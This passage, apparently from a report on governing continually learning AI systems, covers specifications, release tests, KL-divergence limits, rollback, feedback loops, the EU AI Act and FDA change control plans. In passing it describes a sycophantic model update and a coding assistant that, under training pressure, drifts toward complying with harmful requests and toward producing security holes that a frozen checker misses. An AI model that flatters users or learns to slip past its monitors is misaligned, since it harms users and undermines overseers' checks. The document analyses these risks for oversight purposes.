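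The Initiative also suggests checking the model's internals after each batch of updates to see whether the features that produce refusals are still there. These checks would not require anyone to interpret the training data, but the tools for tracking such features as a model learns do not yet exist.

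## Specifying the behaviour of a system that changes

Logs can show that a system's behaviour changed, and sometimes why, but not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose CodeBot refused 20% of requests about software vulnerabilities when its operator first tested it, and refuses 12% six months later. It may have stopped turning away security professionals or started helping attackers. A behavioural specification gives the operator a fixed, written standard for telling these cases apart.

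For example, the specification may say that CodeBot should help people test software they have permission to test, and should refuse to write code for attacking anyone else's. Reviewers can apply this rule to a sample of requests that the old version refused and the new one accepts. If three quarters of the sample are legitimate, about 6 of the 8 percentage points are wanted adaptation and the other 2 are unwanted drift. Without a written rule, reviewers may come to judge each version by the one before it, which had already changed.

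### Rules about outputs, change and updating

A rule about outputs applies however the system changes internally. For example, "CodeBot must not suggest code that sends a user's passwords to an outside server" means the same thing after any number of updates, and testers can check whether CodeBot follows it without seeing the weights. But such a rule only covers behaviour that somebody thought of in advance.

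A limit on change restricts how far the system may differ from a reference version. An operator might require that, on 98% of a fixed set of requests, CodeBot make the same decision as the version the operator first tested. Checking this can reveal changes that nobody anticipated. The limit also counts improvements against the system, such as when CodeBot learns the replacement for a retired library function.

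A rule about the update process might forbid training on certain conversations, require a person to approve each release, or set a minimum trial period. An operator can follow every such rule and still release a bad version. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

### Documents meant to be revised

OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The document sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and how it should behave when nobody has given instructions.

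OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, and its expert testers know the document well. In spring 2025, however, its tests covered conflicting instructions and safety extensively but the rest of the document less well. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. A model could therefore break some of the Spec's rules without failing any test that would block its release.

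*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different kind of document, the Reward Report. It records what a system optimises for and why its designers chose that objective, and they revise the report as the system and its effects change. The objective matters because the same predictions can lead to different actions. A navigation app can use the same traffic forecasts to suggest one route to save time or another to save fuel.

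Developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limitations. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons that issuing a new card with every version would not be enough. The effects of a deployed system build up over successive updates, so they do not come from any one version. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Finally, a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

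The record of expectations is probably the most useful part of a Reward Report for a system that keeps learning. When Cursor left Composer's invalid tool calls out of training, a report could have stated the assumption that such calls are accidents unrelated to task difficulty. It could also have named evidence that would contradict it, such as a higher rate of invalid calls on hard tasks, which would have given someone a reason to plot that rate. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and several other systems, but these examples do not test whether teams that write a report discover problems sooner.

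### Small losses and missed faults

Release tests turn a specification into a decision about each update. They can fail through simple arithmetic, even when every test works as intended.

Suppose CodeBot starts with a safety score of 95 out of 100, and its operator releases an update if it scores no more than 0.5 points below the version it replaces. After 100 updates that each pass this test, the score could be as low as 45. If the operator instead compares every update with the original version and allows a total loss of at most 2 points, the score cannot fall below 93, apart from measurement error.

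A fixed reference also makes slow decline easier to detect. With 1,000 test requests and a score near 95, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so a loss of 0.5 points from one version to the next is too small to distinguish from noise. After ten such losses, the score is 5 points below the original, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference.

The other failure comes from the number of updates. If training produces one faulty update every two days and the tests miss 5% of them, the operator releases a faulty update about every 2/0.05 = 40 days, or nine times a year. A second test that missed only 20% of the faults that the first missed would extend the interval to 200 days, but tests often miss the same faults, as the automated tests and the user trial of GPT-4o did.

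### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will get past the tests, but an operator can limit the harm by first releasing each update to a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. The current version gives a seriously harmful answer in 1 conversation in 100,000, and a faulty update does so in 10 in 100,000. If 1% of conversations use the update, the operator should expect about 10 harmful answers from them on the first day, compared with 1 under the old version. It can then withdraw the update before a full release, which would have caused about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

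Smaller faults take longer to detect. If an update only doubles the rate of harmful answers, from 1 to 2 a day, the operator needs about two weeks to detect the change. By then, a five-hour cycle would have produced 67 newer versions. The operator could update less often or test on more users, but testing on more users would expose more people to the fault.

Rollback restores an earlier model but does not undo the effects of the faulty one. If a faulty recommender has promoted one genre for a month, listeners will still have the tastes they acquired when the old model returns, and the log will still contain their clicks from that month. Unless the operator labels these data and excludes or reweights them, the model may relearn the fault at its next update.

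### Limits on distance from a reference model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it drifts too far. Developers can also build a soft limit into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Let p be the probability that the reference model gives an answer, and q the probability that the new model gives it. Training then maximises

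average reward − c · Σ q·log(q/p),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is a KL divergence, with the new model's probabilities as the weights. The best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to p·exp(reward/c), so it can favour rewarded answers but pays for every move away from the reference.

The choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty. Suppose CodeBot complies with 1% of harmful requests of some kind and refuses the rest. Users give 1 point for compliance and 0 for refusal, and c = 0.5. Each round of training then multiplies the reference model's odds of complying by e², or about 7.4. The table shows the share of these requests that CodeBot complies with.

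| Round of training | Reference is always the original | Reference is the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 80% |

With a moving reference, the penalty slows each step but doesn't limit the total change. Keeping the original reference stops the change at 7%, which may still be far too high.

A large change in rare cases can also stay within a limit on the average distance. Suppose a kind of harmful request makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, and CodeBot goes from refusing 99% of them to accepting 99%. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5, but averaged over all traffic it is only 0.00045. If the operator's limit on average divergence were 0.1, this change would use less than 0.5% of it. Rare but important requests therefore need their own limit.

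### Accepting updates only with statistical confidence

An operator can require evidence that an update is acceptable, rather than releasing it because no test has shown a fault. Suppose the specification allows harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests of a certain kind. A version that answers exactly 1% of them harmfully has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test requests without harm (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the operator requires all 300 answers to be harmless, a version that breaks the rule therefore has at most about a 5% chance of being accepted.

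This is the risk for one update, so about five of 100 borderline versions would pass. To keep the total risk at 5% however many updates follow, the operator can allow a risk of 0.05/(i(i + 1)) for update number i. These risks never add up to more than 0.05, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … approaches 1. The first update then needs 368 clean answers and the hundredth needs 1,216.

The added strictness also blocks good updates. A version that gives harmful answers to only 0.1% of requests would pass the first test 69% of the time, but the hundredth only 30%. Longer tests that tolerate a few harmful answers could reject fewer good versions. Either way, the test requests have to resemble real ones, and reusing them to choose between versions weakens the guarantee.

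### Keeping some parts fixed

Another approach is to let only part of a system learn. For example, a pricing program can learn freely within a price range that a person has set. This separation is harder in a neural network, where safety behaviour and other abilities share the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative nevertheless suggests requiring stable components for safety behaviour and changeable ones for learning.

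Developers can avoid this problem by putting the fixed part outside the network. Suppose a frozen checker examines every suggestion from CodeBot and blocks any in which it recognises a security hole. If 1% of suggestions have a hole and the checker catches 95% of those, 0.05% of all suggestions have a hole and still reach users.

That figure may not last. CodeBot earns rewards only for suggestions that users see, so training favours the kinds of hole that the checker misses. If CodeBot came to make only those kinds of hole, 1% of suggestions would reach users with one, 20 times as many as before, even though the checker had not changed and CodeBot was making no more mistakes than at the start. The operator would have to update the fixed part too, and then test it again.

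### Accuracy rules and hidden feedback loops

A specification for a forecasting system will probably limit its error. If the forecasts influence the outcomes they predict, the system can meet that limit without forecasting any better. Suppose buyers would pay $300,000 for a house if nobody had forecast its price, but a model values it at $330,000. The forecast influences both buyer and seller, and the house sells for $327,000. The measured error is only $3,000, although the forecast was $30,000 above what buyers would otherwise have paid. If everyone followed the forecast exactly, the measured error would be zero whatever price the model forecast.

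*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses this loop in a theoretical model. The algorithm underestimates its own error, and sellers rely on it too much. When the loop settles, sale prices can become erratic compared with what buyers would have wanted without the algorithm. Under some conditions, sellers end up worse off than they would with no algorithm.

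*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes such loops more generally. It treats each round, in which a system gathers data, trains a model and gives predictions to users, as a map from one distribution of data to the next. Its main theorem can be applied to the residuals, which are the differences between outcomes and predictions. The theorem gives one condition under which the residuals shrink to zero and another under which they spread without limit. In one illustration, the standard deviation of the residuals falls from 5 to 0.5 by the tenth round.

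The researchers associate shrinking residuals with a positive feedback loop, which occurs when people use the predictions often and follow them closely. Their experiments on two synthetic data sets agreed with the theory. They tracked the share of residuals close to zero, which an operator could plot too. But a rising share can mean either that the forecasts have improved or that they have begun to influence the outcomes. An operator also can't easily check the theorem's conditions from the system's design before deployment, because they concern the sequence of distributions.

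The specification must therefore define where to measure the error. For example, it could require a house-price model to have an average error of at most $10,000 on a random group of houses whose buyers and sellers have not seen a forecast. The randomised holdout described in the previous section would provide such a group.

### What written rules and tests can miss

Release tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o update that its tests would never catch everything, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style.

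A test also becomes less informative when people or training select for passing it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose every candidate update has the same fault, and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the operator discards each failure and trains again, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 candidates will pass, despite being no better than the others. An operator can keep a second set of tests hidden and use it rarely, but each use reveals a little about what passes.

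A specification can also become outdated. CodeBot's specification may require an encryption method that researchers later find to be unsafe. CodeBot would then have to keep recommending the unsafe method to pass the test. The operator has to revise the rule, but if the operator revises rules to fit whatever the system has started doing, they no longer provide a fixed standard.

One solution is to test both versions of the system against both versions of the specification, as in this invented example.

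| | Old specification | New specification |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of CodeBot | 95 | 88 |
| New version of CodeBot | 93 | 94 |

The new specification lowered the old version's score from 95 to 88, and the update then raised it to 94. Readers would miss both changes if the company reported only the first and last scores. Under the old specification, the update lowered the score from 95 to 93, and reviewers can check whether those 2 points were lost on the outdated encryption rule or on a rule that still matters.

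Rules for one system may also fail to constrain a group. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) lists Goodhart's law among the risks of training several agents. The five navigation firms in the earlier example are stable alone but not together. A useful rule would have to limit their total influence or coordinate their updates, and no single firm can do either. Someone outside the firms would have to set the limit and decide each firm's share, including when a new competitor arrives.

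### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its most detailed requirements to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A music recommender or an ordinary coding assistant normally belongs to neither group.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article does not list what a log must contain, so it does not specifically require logs to record the system's propensities or the data behind each update. Article 19 normally requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system drifted slowly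 over two years, its provider might have deleted the logs of the first version.

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit.

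It is also unclear which feedback loops count, since a house-price model can distort the market without being biased against anyone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis from 2025, treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside changes such as a hospital getting a new X-ray machine. On that reading, the house-price loop could still come under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's lifetime.

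A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of software architecture as an example. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

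A lender, for instance, could plan to retrain its credit model every month on new repayment data, keeping the same inputs and setting fixed limits on error and on differences between groups of applicants. Monthly versions within those limits should not need a new assessment. A version that used applicants' social media posts would be outside the plan. The exception therefore gives providers a reason to write down how far a system may change, though the article doesn't specify how narrow the description has to be.

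In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of these requirements. Articles 12 and 15 now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15(4) or 43(4). The EU did not postpone Article 43, but the article has little practical effect before the new dates because the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from then.

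The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether learning alone can count as a change of design. If it cannot, a lender could release a credit model in November 2027 and let it learn for years without having to meet the requirements, even if the model became very different from the one it released.

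The amendment also gives systems that "learn from their environment" their own code in the list that describes which kinds of AI an outside assessor is competent to examine. And it allows companies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct serious bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Without this permission, a lender could not easily check whether its retraining was gradually excluding an ethnic group, but the amendment does not require such checks.

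### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission before selling such a device, and may need it again for significant changes. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can ask at the start for permission to make later changes.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the agency first issued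 this guidance in final form in December 2024. The FDA published the current version in August 2025.

The approach predates the guidance. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, and its manufacturer used such a plan to cover future modifications.

For software of this kind, a plan might allow retraining on images from additional ultrasound machines. It could require each new version, when tested on a fixed set of scans, to match expert judgements at least as often as the authorised version does. Comparing every version with the authorised one would prevent the gradual loss in the earlier example, where each update only had to come close to its predecessor.

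Such plans work best when a manufacturer can predict what will change and measure whether the result is acceptable, as it can when adding a new ultrasound machine. Describing in advance how a chatbot's manner may change after a million conversations is much harder, as is choosing a test that would show when the change had gone too far.
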